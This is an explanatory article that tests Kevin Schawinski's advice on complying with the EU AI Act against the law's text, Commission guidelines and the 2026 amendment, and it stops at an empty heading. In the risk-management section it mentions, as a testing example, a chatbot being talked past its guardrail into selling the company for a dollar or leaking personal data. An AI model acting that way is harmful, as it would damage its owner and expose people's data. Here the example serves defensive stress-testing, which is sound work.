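# Kevin Schawinski on complying with the EU AI Act

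## Kevin Schawinski and how he explains the EU AI Act

Kevin Schawinski is a Swiss astrophysicist and the co-founder and chief executive of Modulos, a Zurich company that sells software for AI governance, the policies, records and checks an organisation uses to control its use of AI. He was a professor of astronomy at ETH Zurich until 2018, when Modulos began. He now tells companies how to comply with the EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the European Union's law on AI systems and models, in force since August 2024. He also helps write the technical standards for the Act. Modulos' *EU AI Act compliance, one AI system at a time* lists him as an expert in two working groups of JTC 21, the joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC that drafts those standards.

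### A company built around a draft law

Before Modulos moved into compliance, it made software that automated the search for a good machine-learning model and then helped the customer improve the data, on the theory that data had become the real limit on performance, according to its profile on startup.ch, a directory of Swiss start-ups. Even then, the company mentioned coming EU rules as a reason to buy. Schawinski describes the move into compliance in Fiddler's *What the EU AI Act Really Means with Kevin Schawinski*, an interview from autumn 2024. About three years earlier, he recalls, he and his colleagues read the early draft of the Act, tried to work out what it would imply as law, and saw "a fantastic opportunity to build a product" for a time when AI itself would be a regulated product. That would have been in 2021, the year the European Commission published its proposal.

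Schawinski advises companies to list their AI systems, set up risk management and seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. His company, Modulos, sells software for all of these steps. Its investors are also counting on the Act to bring in business. In a July press release, Modulos (2025) announced CHF 8.7 million in new funding and named the Act's August 2026 deadline as a source of growth. "This is just the beginning," Schawinski told Silicon Canals, a technology news site, about the market for AI governance.

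This gives him a reason to read the Act as broad, strict and urgent, though it doesn't make his advice wrong. Where the text is unclear, his errors are most likely to be in that direction. His committee seat presumably lets him see standards earlier than most consultants do, but it also means he helps draft the kind of documents that his company turns into software.

### What he has said in his own name

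The record is thin, and some of what looks like his is not.

The earliest item may be a video, Modulos' *How to survive the EU AI Act* (2024), which the company posted on 10 December 2024 with a warning that it was recorded before the Act passed. Its description mentions stories about building a start-up, AI in astronomy and an argument over remote work, so the video is a poor guide to the final text. Modulos' *The EU AI Act* (2023), a blog post of 9 December 2023, is more substantial. It explains the law by the same two principles that Schawinski would use in the interview ten months later, and it dates the company's first look at the drafts to "over two years ago", which fits his own account. But the byline is the company's and the post ends by offering a demonstration of the software, so it counts as the view of Modulos.

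On 13 March 2024, the day the European Parliament approved the Act, Modulos (2024) published Schawinski's signed, two-sentence statement on the law. He welcomed a shift from best-practice guidelines to binding requirements, compared the law's likely influence with that of EU data protection law, and called its approach "rights-centric".

The Fiddler interview is by far Schawinski's fullest statement. The host was Krishna Gade, whose company Fiddler sells AI monitoring, so both men had something to gain from companies monitoring their models. Gade mentions that California's governor had vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 that week, so they recorded the interview in about the start of October 2024. Podcast Addict's *What the EU AI Act Really Means with Kevin Schawinski* (2024) gives the release date as 25 October. In Schweizer Monat's *USA, China, EU*, Schawinski talks in German with Jean-Marc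 Hensch about start-ups, regulation and geopolitics. That conversation must come from after his ETH years, since the magazine introduces him as a former professor.

Later material is sparse. GRC World Forums, a conference organiser, lists a talk by him on 18 September 2025 about reporting digital risk to company boards. Its biography of him credits him with advising the Swiss Federal Council on AI and with turning regulatory requirements into "competitive advantages". Modulos sponsored the event. The company's posts on the Act are still unsigned, including *EU AI Act Omnibus Published* (2026), which covers the amendment that postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Signed articles and LinkedIn posts by Schawinski on the Act are hard to find for any year from 2021 to 2026. His available advice therefore comes mostly from one conversation of about 45 minutes, four months before the first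 of the Act's duties applied.

### The Act in outline

Spence's *The inside story of the EU's AI Act* gives the early history in the words of Gabriele Mazzini, the Act's lead author. The Commission published a discussion paper in February 2020 and a formal proposal in April 2021. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then negotiated the proposal and, in Mazzini's view, kept adding to the text when they should have refined it. They reached political agreement in December 2023, and Parliament approved the text in March 2024 with 523 votes in favour. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and most duties were to take effect in stages after that.

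The two roles that matter most are provider and deployer. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its work. A software firm that sells a tool for ranking job applicants is a provider, and the employer that uses the tool is a deployer, with fewer duties. An employer that builds such a tool and runs it under its own name is a provider too.

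What either of them must do depends on the use. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, sets out the usual four tiers:

- Prohibited practices, such as social scoring, are illegal.
- High-risk systems, such as those for hiring, may go on the market only if they meet detailed requirements.
- Limited-risk systems, such as generative AI, carry duties of transparency: a customer chatbot, for example, has to make clear that it is a machine.
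- Minimal-risk systems are everything else, and the Act leaves them largely alone.

The ladder is a teaching aid. In *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (2025), the law professors Margot Kaminski and Andrew Selbst count only three tiers and compare them to a traffic light, but they acknowledge that one system can fall into several categories. Modulos has moved away from the ladder. Its current guidance applies separate tests to every system and adds up the resulting duties. Under this approach, an image generator must mark its output and have safeguards against producing content that the Act now bans.

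### GDPR as the starting frame

When Gade asked what the Act is, Schawinski began with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016 and which he called "the best mental frame" for the new law. He said that GDPR covers the data and the AI Act covers the algorithm. He also said the EU hoped to repeat the success of GDPR, which had made companies in the United States and elsewhere take data protection seriously. He expected other countries to write variations on the Act, as California had done with GDPR.

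The comparison with GDPR is a helpful place to start for a manager who remembers that law. Both laws are EU regulations, which apply directly in all 27 member states, and both reach foreign companies. The comparison is much weaker on enforcement. GDPR gives individuals rights that they can use themselves. A person can complain to a data protection authority and, if dissatisfied with its answer, sue the authority in a national court. Kaminski and Selbst find no individual right of redress in the AI Act. Someone harmed by an AI system has to rely on other laws, and the authorities that enforce the Act focus mainly on products on the market. Getting ready for requests from individuals, as companies did for GDPR, would therefore be the wrong way to prepare for the Act.

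The two laws overlap more than "data" and "algorithm" suggest. A bank that scores loan applicants processes personal data and has to satisfy both. In places the AI Act loosens GDPR, for instance by letting developers process sensitive data such as race, under safeguards, to find and correct bias. Schawinski gave an example of the overlap himself. GDPR lets people demand that a company delete their data, but when he asked lawyers from several European countries whether that extends to the weights of a trained model, he got no firm answer.

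Kaminski and Selbst also doubt his forecast that countries around the world will imitate the Act. They think it is badly designed for adoption elsewhere and see deregulatory pressure growing in both Europe and the United States. Schawinski was more hopeful, though he too warned other countries against copying the text, because so much of it is EU-specific language that loses its meaning elsewhere.

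### Products, risk and the insulin pump

Schawinski's explanation centers on two decisions that he says were not obvious when the EU made them. The first was to regulate products rather than the technology. The Act applies to the product with AI inside, whether the AI is the latest large language model or a simple logistic regression (how far the legal definition of AI covers such simple methods is a separate question). It does not specify how many layers a neural network may have or what score it must reach on an accuracy test. The second decision was to make duties grow with risk. In Schawinski's example, the same model is far riskier when used to decide who gets credit than when used to decide which emails are spam, and the law treats it accordingly.

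The example holds up well, because assessing the creditworthiness of individuals is on the Act's list of high-risk uses and spam filtering is not. Modulos lists the duties of a provider of a high-risk system: risk management, checks on the training data, a technical file, logs, human oversight, a quality management system, an assessment before sale and an entry in an EU database. None of these applies to spam filtering. But "grow" is a loose word, since the duties rise in steps. A system just inside the high-risk list has all of these duties, while one just outside it has almost none, which is why so much of the practical argument is about exactly which systems the list covers.

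Schawinski says the Act inherited its structure from the EU's medical device regulation, which many of the Act's drafters had worked on before. Perhaps his most useful suggestion is that anyone puzzled by the Act think through the steps of bringing an X-ray machine or an insulin pump to market, "and then a lot of things fall into place".

He is right about the Act's structure. Kaminski and Selbst trace the high-risk rules to the New Legislative Framework, the common template for EU product safety law, which also covers medical devices, toys, lifts and construction products. The law sets essential requirements for safety. Before sale, the maker must complete a conformity assessment, which shows that the product and its safety arrangements meet those requirements. The maker then applies the CE mark and may sell the product anywhere in the EU, and national market surveillance authorities monitor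 it afterwards. The high-risk regime puts AI systems through broadly the same process as an insulin pump.

His remark about the drafters is harder to confirm. Mazzini told Spence that he had worked on technology projects in sub-Saharan Africa and then on law and technology at the Commission, but didn't mention medical devices. He was one of many drafters, so this does not refute Schawinski. The remark matters little anyway, because the shared template explains the resemblance regardless of who drafted the Act.

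A more serious difficulty is that the AI Act protects fundamental rights, including privacy and equal treatment, with the same methods used for physical hazards that a manufacturer can measure, such as the dose from an X-ray machine. Kaminski and Selbst argue that a framework for predicting and measuring harm suits physical safety much better than human rights. They add that managing risks to rights, rather than protecting the rights themselves, arguably assumes that some harm will remain and is acceptable. Schawinski called the Act rights-centric in March 2024, but by October he was describing it as consumer protection and product safety. Article 1 gives some support to both descriptions, since it promises a high level of protection for fundamental rights alongside a better-functioning market and wider uptake of AI, but the October one better describes what a company has to do.

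It still leaves out some of the bans, which are late political additions with little connection to product safety. The ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, for example, was not in the Commission's proposal and came in through Parliament. The larger omission is general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can do many tasks and go into many products. Product safety law is written for cases where one company makes a product for a particular purpose and another uses it for that purpose. ChatGPT, which appeared during negotiations over the Act, did not fit that pattern, so lawmakers wrote separate rules for providers of general-purpose models. Those rules apply to the model itself, before anyone has chosen a use for it, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the Act regulates products and not technology.

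Schawinski knew about these rules and discussed them with Gade, but he explained them in terms of products. He said that a toy maker cannot use a component without knowing what it is, and that a bank cannot build an application on a model it knows nothing about. This is sound advice for the bank, because whoever builds a product on someone else's model takes on much of the responsibility and needs the model maker's documentation. But it leaves out the model maker's own legal duties. He also said that the United States was diverging from Europe most on rules specific to language models. He meant best practices for using such models, but by then the EU had a whole chapter of law on the models themselves.

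The rest of his interpretation still holds after the 2026 amendment. The amendment moved dates and changed some rules, but the law firm DLA Piper says the Act's risk-based structure is still in place.

### Companies outside the EU

Schawinski told a largely American audience that the Act's reach beyond Europe is deliberate. He said that if a person in Germany or Spain can log on to a company's website and buy a service, that is "certainly sufficient" to bring the company under the law. He added that the Act could apply even when a company and its customer are both in North America, if the system's output has a material effect in the EU.

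The first point is a fair paraphrase for a company that offers its system to European customers, because a provider that puts an AI system on the EU market is covered wherever it has its headquarters. The second needs more care. Article 2, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026) reproduces it, extends to providers and deployers in other countries where the system's output is "used in the Union", which is a different test from whether it has an effect there. Suppose an American vendor scores job applicants for a Canadian employer. If the employer's Berlin office hires on the basis of the scores, it uses the output in the EU and the Act applies. If the Toronto office uses them to turn down a candidate who lives in Berlin, the decision has an effect in the EU, but it is arguable whether anyone has used the output there. Schawinski said only that such a company "might" be covered.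 A firm in that position should ask where its customers use the results, and get legal advice if the answer is unclear.

A provider from outside the EU that sells a high-risk system there must appoint an authorised representative established in the EU. Schawinski did not mention this requirement, but Modulos notes it in its guidance for American companies.

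## Listing AI systems and finding their risk category

When Gade asked for practical steps, Schawinski said to start by listing every AI application in the company, and predicted that people would be surprised by how many they found. The Act does not require this list, but a company probably could not comply without one, because nearly every duty applies to a particular system and depends on whether the company is its provider or its deployer.

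Schawinski did not say what the list should contain, but Modulos' *EU AI Act Primer* recommends including systems that the company builds, uses or buys, along with "shadow AI" that staff have adopted without central oversight. Each entry should also state the system's purpose, because the Act classifies systems mainly by what the provider intends them for. An entry that reads only "chatbot" is therefore less useful than "chatbot, drafts marketing copy" or "chatbot, compares job applicants". An employer that sets up a general chatbot to rank applicants may, under Article 25, become the provider of a high-risk system and take on the duties of one.

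### Regression models and if-then rules

Schawinski warned that the Act uses a legal definition of AI, and that "very simple algorithms", even a linear regression or an if-then-else statement, could fall under that definition. He thought the American phrase "automated decision system" better described what lawmakers have in mind.

Article 3(1) of the Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. Adapting is optional, so a model that never changes after training still counts. Most of the argument is about the word "infers". Recital 12 excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, so a rule an HR manager types in to reject applicants without a driving licence is not AI.

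The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition also exclude basic data processing, such as sorting a spreadsheet; programs built on classical heuristics, such as an old-fashioned chess program; and very simple predictions, such as using last year's average sales as this year's forecast. They are less clear on regression. They list linear and logistic regression among the established optimisation methods that fall outside the definition, but they also treat supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as a normal way to build AI. A logistic regression trained on past loans fits both descriptions, and scoring individuals' credit is a high-risk use, so a bank would be rash to rely on the exclusion.

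Schawinski's warning is right about regression but too strong for a simple hand-written rule, though he said only "could" and was speaking before the guidelines existed. His American phrase is also too broad, since the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) points out that some automated decision systems are outside the Act. Elaborate rule-based software can't be excluded as easily as a single rule, because the 2026 amendment lists expert systems among the kinds of AI that notified bodies may assess. The easy solution is to put doubtful systems in the inventory with a sentence on why they do or don't count.

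### Finding the prohibited systems first

Schawinski's next step was to find and withdraw any prohibited applications. The bans were not yet in force, but this order makes sense whether or not they are, because documentation cannot make a prohibited practice legal.

He thought companies were most likely to be running two kinds: "real time biometrics" and real-time emotion recognition. His example of the second was interview software that analyzes video of a candidate and reports that the candidate is nervous and probably lying. He said such products would "probably" soon be illegal.

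Schawinski could have been firmer. Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices extend the ban to recruitment, even though a job candidate does not yet have a workplace. They also limit it to systems that use biometric data, such as a face or a voice, so it does not cover software that infers an applicant's mood from a written application. The Act does not count physical states such as pain or fatigue as emotions, so a system that detects when a driver is falling asleep is not covered either. The ban also does not apply to a call centre that analyses its customers' voices for anger, but emotion recognition is on the high-risk list.

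Real-time biometrics was a less useful warning for most of his listeners. Article 5(1)(h) bans real-time remote biometric identification only when someone uses it for law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces. Even there the police may use it where strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- to search for missing people or for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack;
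- to find a suspect in one of the serious crimes that the Act lists.

This ban does not cover an office door that checks an employee's face against her own badge photo. The door is not on the high-risk list either. The law firm Lewis Silkin notes that the list excludes systems that only confirm that people are who they say they are. A shop that compares every customer's face with a watchlist is also outside this ban, but it is subject to the high-risk rules and, before those, data protection law.

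The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists nine prohibited practices. The original bans include harmful manipulation, exploiting people's vulnerabilities, social scoring, predicting that an individual will commit a crime, scraping facial images in bulk from the internet or CCTV, and sorting people by biometrics to deduce certain protected characteristics.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the ninth ban, which covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It has applied since 2 December 2026. A provider breaks the ban by selling a system made for this purpose, or a general image generator that foreseeably and repeatedly produces such material and lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using a system in order to make such material.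 A company that offers image generation and checked its products against the bans in early 2025 therefore has to check them again.

### Two routes into the high-risk category

Once a company has removed its prohibited systems, it has to find the high-risk ones. The first route to high-risk status, through Annex I, covers products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. An AI system is high-risk by this route if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment.

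The 2026 amendment narrowed the meaning of "safety component". A component now qualifies only if it is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or performance does not qualify. For example, AI that stops lift doors from closing on a passenger is a safety component, but AI that sends lifts to busy floors to shorten the wait is not, unless its failure could hurt someone. The amendment also moved machinery to a part of Annex I where the Act's high-risk requirements do not apply directly. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery law.

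The second route, Annex III, covers many more ordinary software companies. It lists particular uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Schawinski called it a "strange mixture" of very specific and very generic items. In his summary, anything to do with HR, education or the administration of justice is high-risk, and so is "anything the government does".

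According to the draft guidelines, Annex III's list of high-risk uses is exhaustive, and most AI systems in its eight areas are not high-risk. In employment, the list covers recruitment and selection, as well as decisions about people already at work, such as promotion, dismissal, monitoring and the allocation of tasks by personal traits. *Employment Spotlight*, a note on the draft by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, distinguishes tools that materially influence someone's career from those with a purely logistical or informational role. HR software that finds a free room for an interview, for example, is not high-risk.

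"Anything the government does" is less accurate. Annex III includes decisions on public benefits, emergency dispatch and much of the work of police, border authorities and courts, but it does not include a system that a city uses to plan refuse collection. A company can use his summary to decide where to look hardest, but it would put many systems in the wrong category if it used the summary to classify them.

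He was more careful about critical digital infrastructure. He thought infrastructure could count as critical if its failure might cause real-world harm, but added that nobody really knew where the line would be. The Act gives more guidance than that, because Recital 55 points to a list in another EU law that includes cloud providers, data centres and internet exchange points. Annex III covers only AI used as a safety component in running that infrastructure. The recital gives the example of a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre, and excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. Schawinski's question about what happens on failure is useful, but a company should ask it about the AI component, not the infrastructure as a whole.

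### The exemption in Article 6(3)

A system with a use listed in Annex III can still escape the high-risk category if it does not materially influence the decision. Article 6(3), which Schawinski did not mention in the interview, requires it to meet at least one of four conditions. It must be intended to:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as spotting duplicate applications;
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a report;
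- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepare for an assessment, for instance by finding the relevant legal provisions.

The exemption is narrow in practice. Under the draft guidelines, a tool that scores or ranks its inputs does more than a procedural task, and one that recommends an outcome does more than preparatory work. A provider cannot avoid the high-risk category by adding a person who approves the result. A system that profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate things such as their performance, reliability or behaviour, is always high-risk. The Commission also assesses connected components together, including AI agents that pass work to each other, so splitting a ranking tool into smaller modules does not exempt it.

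The provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies. It has to document its reasoning before the system goes on the market, give the document to the authorities if they ask, and register the system in the EU database. The 2026 amendment kept the registration duty but shortened the form, so providers no longer have to summarize the grounds for the exemption or list the countries where the system is on sale. Modulos concludes that classifying a system out of scope to avoid obligations "no longer works". That is an exaggeration, since documenting the reasoning and filling in a short registration form is far less work than meeting all the high-risk duties.

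### Some care for every system

Much of this interpretation could still change. Article 6(5) required the Commission to publish its classification guidelines by 2 February 2026, but it published only a draft, on 19 May. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the software vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. The Commission had apparently not adopted one by late November. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Market surveillance authorities will probably still start from them, so a company that disagrees with them should write down why.

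Under the draft, the Commission would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, because those uses would count as intended. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising showed the product screening applicants. This part of the draft could matter a great deal if it is kept.

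Given this sort of uncertainty, Schawinski recommends treating every application with "some level of care". If a system then turns out to be high-risk, the company has less work to do and may avoid having its product off the market "for six months or a year". He gave no basis for that figure, but the concern is reasonable, because a provider that has kept no record of its training data or tests may find it very hard to reconstruct one later.

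Whether the advice is good depends on how much care he means. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, says the Commission estimates extra compliance costs of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain kinds of high-risk system. The figure is second-hand and gives an order of magnitude at best. At that rate, a company that gave 50 low-risk systems the full high-risk treatment would spend about €1.2 million to €2 million on requirements that do not apply to them. It would also take its specialists away from the few systems that could do real damage.

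The chance of a late reclassification also varies, from close to zero for a spam filter to considerable for a tool that helps sort applications for benefits. The Commission can also add uses to Annex III, so the law may cover more systems later. Lewis Silkin notes that a recent Commission review raised tenant screening, debt collection and mental health chatbots as candidates for tighter rules. It would make sense to give most systems a few lines in the inventory (purpose, data, people affected, reason for the classification) and keep fuller test records for those near the boundary of Annex III. Schawinski did not draw this distinction, but it is compatible with what he said.

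### Three products from one supplier

Suppose a company in Lyon develops three products and sells them to employers under its own name, which makes it the provider of all three. The first scores candidates' emotions during video interviews, the second ranks CVs, and the third filters spam from the HR department's inbox. All three are AI systems because they use models trained on data.

The emotion scorer analyzes job candidates' faces and voices and has no medical or safety purpose, so Article 5 prohibits it. The supplier has to withdraw it from the EU market, and customers have to stop using it. The exemption in Article 6(3) doesn't apply, because it covers only systems on the high-risk list. A version that assessed only the written transcript of each interview would probably avoid this ban, but it would still evaluate candidates and so would be high-risk.

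The CV ranker is not banned or part of a product regulated under Annex I, but it falls under the employment heading of Annex III. The Commission's example for that heading is CV-sorting software. The exemption does not apply, even if a recruiter makes the final choice, because ranking is more than a narrow procedural task and the product evaluates people from their personal data, which is profiling. The ranker is therefore high-risk, and once those rules apply, the supplier will need to complete a conformity assessment before selling it. A separate tool that only converted CVs to a common format could qualify for the exemption if the supplier documented its assessment and registered the tool, but not if the tool were a module feeding the ranker.

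The spam filter is not prohibited and is not on either high-risk list. It does not need the exemption, so the supplier has nothing to register. That would change if the supplier agreed to a customer's request for a version that also discarded applications from unsuitable candidates. The supplier would then have to classify the product again because it would be screening job applicants, even if it were still called a spam filter.

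## Managing risk and showing that a system conforms

Schawinski told Gade in the Fiddler interview that once a company has its inventory, it should bring people from across the business together to set up AI governance. He thought the most important result would be a written policy on how the company uses AI. The policy should cover values as well as procedures, including what the company expects of its AI systems, developers, users and customers. He added that the Act calls for a quality management system and a risk management system, both designed for AI.

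That is true of fewer companies than he implied, because Articles 9 to 15 and 17 bind only the providers of high-risk systems. A bank that uses a high-risk system bought from someone else has fewer duties, under Article 26. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. The Act does not require the bank to have its own quality management system, and it does not require a statement of values from anyone. The closest requirement is in Article 17, which calls for written policies and a document setting out the responsibilities of managers and staff. A policy is still worth having, if only because somebody needs clear authority to stop a launch.

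### The risk management cycle

In Schawinski's process for managing risk, the company lists what could go wrong, rates each risk by likelihood and impact, chooses a remedy, applies it and checks whether it worked. It then keeps monitoring, because models "start misbehaving after some time", and repeats the process when one does.

His example was a chatbot whose owner might worry that it will insult people, leak personal data or "accidentally" sell the company for a dollar. Such a sale would be very bad, so the owner adds a guardrail, which is software that checks what goes into or comes out of the model. The owner might then try a few hundred times to talk the chatbot into a sale, record how often it agrees, and keep counting after launch. Schawinski said that this mitigates the risk but does not eliminate it.

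Article 9 is very close to this. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current text, which requires a "continuous iterative process" over the system's whole life. The provider identifies known and reasonably foreseeable risks, estimates them for both normal use and foreseeable misuse, adds any risks found through monitoring, and takes measures until the remaining risk is acceptable. The Act also defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, the same two factors Schawinski uses to rate it.

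Article 9 also ranks the remedies, which Schawinski did not. A provider must first design out the risk as far as is technically feasible, then control what remains, and then inform deployers and, where appropriate, train them. It is therefore better to deny a chatbot the power to conclude contracts than to grant that power and add a guardrail.

The dollar example is misleading in one respect, because Article 9 is about risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and selling the company for a dollar mainly hurts its owners. Schawinski also suggested rating the "impact on the business". A company can keep risks to people and risks to the business in one register, but it should score them separately. Otherwise, the risk that a CV ranker unfairly rejects women could end up near the bottom of the list if it does little harm to the supplier's business.

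Modulos' *How to Comply with the EU AI Act* pairs the other high-risk articles with typical documents. Set beside Schawinski's advice, they look like this:

| Schawinski's advice | Article | What the provider needs |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management cycle | 9 | Risk register showing remedies and remaining risk |
| Representative training data | 10 | Records of data sources, gaps and checks for bias |
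| Model documentation | 11, 13 | Technical file before sale; instructions for deployers |
| Continuous monitoring | 12, 17 | Automatic logs; a system for monitoring after sale |
| Not mentioned | 14 | Means for a person to override or stop the system |
| Error metrics, guardrails, security | 15 | Tests of accuracy, robustness and resistance to attack |
| Quality management system | 17 | Written procedures and assigned responsibilities |

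Human oversight is the main thing missing from his list. Under Article 14, a recruiter who uses a CV ranker must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much, and disregard its ranking. The supplier has to design the ranker from the start to make this possible.

Most of the other requirements are part of the quality management system. Article 17 lists thirteen elements it must include, among them risk management, design control, testing, data management, incident reporting and dealings with the authorities. A bank that provides a high-risk system can meet most of these requirements through the internal governance it already has under financial services law, but not those for risk management, monitoring after sale or incident reporting. The European Parliament and Council explain in the recitals of the 2026 amendment that it extends a simplified version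 of the quality management system from microenterprises to small and medium-sized companies in general.

### Thresholds and good faith

Gade said that Fiddler's customers often ask what thresholds would satisfy a regulator. Schawinski replied that he wished the Act had "a nice appendix" with the numbers. Instead it has phrases such as "sufficiently representative", which a data scientist can't test directly. He advised companies to choose their own metrics and limits, write down the reasons, and show that they adapt when something goes wrong. He said the reasons "might not be too, too deep". He thought that until there is a long record of court decisions, a company making a good-faith effort would be fine in most cases.

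Schawinski is right that the Act contains no pass mark for accuracy or bias, but it requires the provider to set one. Article 9(8) requires providers to test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. A provider that measures an error rate of 4% and then adopts a limit of 5% has done this in the wrong order. Weak reasons for the limit are also risky, because it has to suit the system's purpose. Missing 2% of good candidates may be tolerable in a CV ranker, but missing 2% of heart attacks in a system that dispatches ambulances probably is not. Article 15 also requires the provider to state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, where customers and authorities can check it.

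Articles 8 to 17 do not excuse a provider that breaches them in good faith. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system does not conform must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Good records can work against a provider that ignores them, because a log of steadily worsening results shows that it had such a reason.

Authorities consider a company's efforts to comply when they set a fine. *CHAPTER XII*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the Act's penalties chapter, lists the factors, including the safeguards the company had in place, its cooperation, what it did to reduce the harm, and whether the infringement was intentional or negligent. A company that infringed the Act neither intentionally nor negligently might escape a fine. GDPR has the same wording about intent and negligence, and in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Deutsche Wohnen* that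 authorities may fine a company under GDPR only if it was at fault in one of these ways, though the court may read the AI Act differently. But a well-meaning company can still be negligent if it should have known better.

A better argument for Schawinski's view is that several requirements are themselves about effort or judgement. For example, data must be free of errors "to the best extent possible", and the remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". For these requirements, a careful written record may make the difference between compliance and a breach. It won't help a provider that has no technical file, no logs or no entry in the EU database. Nobody can yet say how strict the authorities will be, because the high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

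### Fairness and the four-fifths rule

Schawinski finds conversations about fairness metrics fascinating because customers have to define their values "and write them down in code". Everyone wants a fair model at first, but then has to choose between equality of opportunity and equality of outcome. He said that Europe has no number to guide this choice, while the United States has one in its law on disparate impact. Under that doctrine, an employment practice can be unlawful if it harms one group more than others without good justification, even if nobody intended the harm.

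He did not name the number, but he presumably meant the four-fifths rule in the federal *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* of 1978. Under this rule of thumb, a selection rate for one group that is below 80% of the rate for the most successful group is evidence of adverse impact. Suppose the Lyon supplier tests its CV ranker on 200 men and 200 women, and the tool shortlists 60 of the men and 40 of the women:

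- selection rate for men: 60 / 200 = 30%
- selection rate for women: 40 / 200 = 20%
- ratio: 20% / 30% = 0.67

The ratio is below 0.8, so the tool fails. It needed to shortlist at least 48 women to pass. Failing does not prove discrimination, because the employer can still argue that the selection method is related to the job and necessary for the business. The ratio also does not depend on sample size. Six of 20 men and four of 20 women would give the same 0.67, but with so few people, the gap could easily be due to chance. With 200 in each group, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time if the tool treated both groups alike.

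The same results can look fair by another measure. Suppose 90 of the men and 60 of the women were qualified, and everyone on the shortlist was qualified. The tool then picked two-thirds of the qualified men (60 of 90) and of the qualified women (40 of 60), so it gave qualified candidates equal opportunity but still failed the four-fifths rule. Someone has to decide which measure matters more and who counts as qualified, and the second decision is hard if the only evidence is a history of biased hiring. This supports Schawinski's point about values.

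The American 80% figure has less official backing than when he recommended it. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. Applicants can still sue under the doctrine, because Congress wrote it into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991 and the order could not repeal it. Some states also have similar laws. But the agencies can withdraw their own guidelines without Congress, so an employer that relies on the 80% figure should check that it is still in effect.

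In Europe, a ratio of 0.8 is no defence by itself, because EU equality law sets no fixed ratio. The legal test is whether a neutral practice puts one group at a particular disadvantage and whether the employer can justify it. The Lyon supplier could still adopt 0.8 as one of its own thresholds under Article 9(8), if it explained why. Comparing men with women is fairly easy because sex is not a specially protected category of data under GDPR. Ethnic origin is specially protected, so to use it the supplier would have to meet the conditions in the Act's new Article 4a, which require that no other data would suffice, that access is tightly controlled, and that the supplier deletes the data after correcting the bias. The 2026 amendment gives deployers the same option, so an employer could run the check itself.

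### Who carries out the conformity assessment

Most systems in Annex III will never be assessed by an outside body, though Schawinski's descriptions suggest that they would be. He called conformity assessment "basically like an audit process" and later spoke of high-risk systems being "certified" for the EU market.

Article 43 has three main routes:

- **Annex III, areas 2 to 8.** For uses such as education, employment and credit scoring, the provider assesses its own system. No notified body takes part.
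- **Annex III, area 1 (biometrics).** The provider may assess its own system only if it has fully applied harmonised standards, or substitute specifications adopted by the Commission, that cover the requirements. Otherwise it needs a notified body, which examines the quality management system and the technical file.
- **Annex I products.** The maker follows the procedure in the law for that product, such as the medical device regulation, and the assessment also covers the Act's requirements.

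The Lyon supplier takes the first route for its CV ranker. It checks its quality management system against Article 17 and its technical file against the requirements for the system, and confirms that it designed and monitors the product as the file describes. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark, registers the ranker and keeps the documents for ten years. This procedure does not produce a certificate, so the supplier has no "AI Act certificate" to give a customer who asks for one.

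Software that detects anger in callers' voices, or compares shoppers' faces with a watchlist, belongs to the biometric group. Its providers would probably need a notified body if they had to complete the conformity assessment today, because harmonised standards for the system requirements in Articles 8 to 15 do not yet appear to be in place. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

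An obvious weakness of self-assessment is that the provider judges its own compliance. The Act allows the Commission to extend assessment by notified bodies to the other seven areas later.

A provider must also repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment do not count as substantial modifications. A supplier that plans to retrain its ranker every month should therefore describe the retraining, and its limits, in the first technical file.

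### ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286

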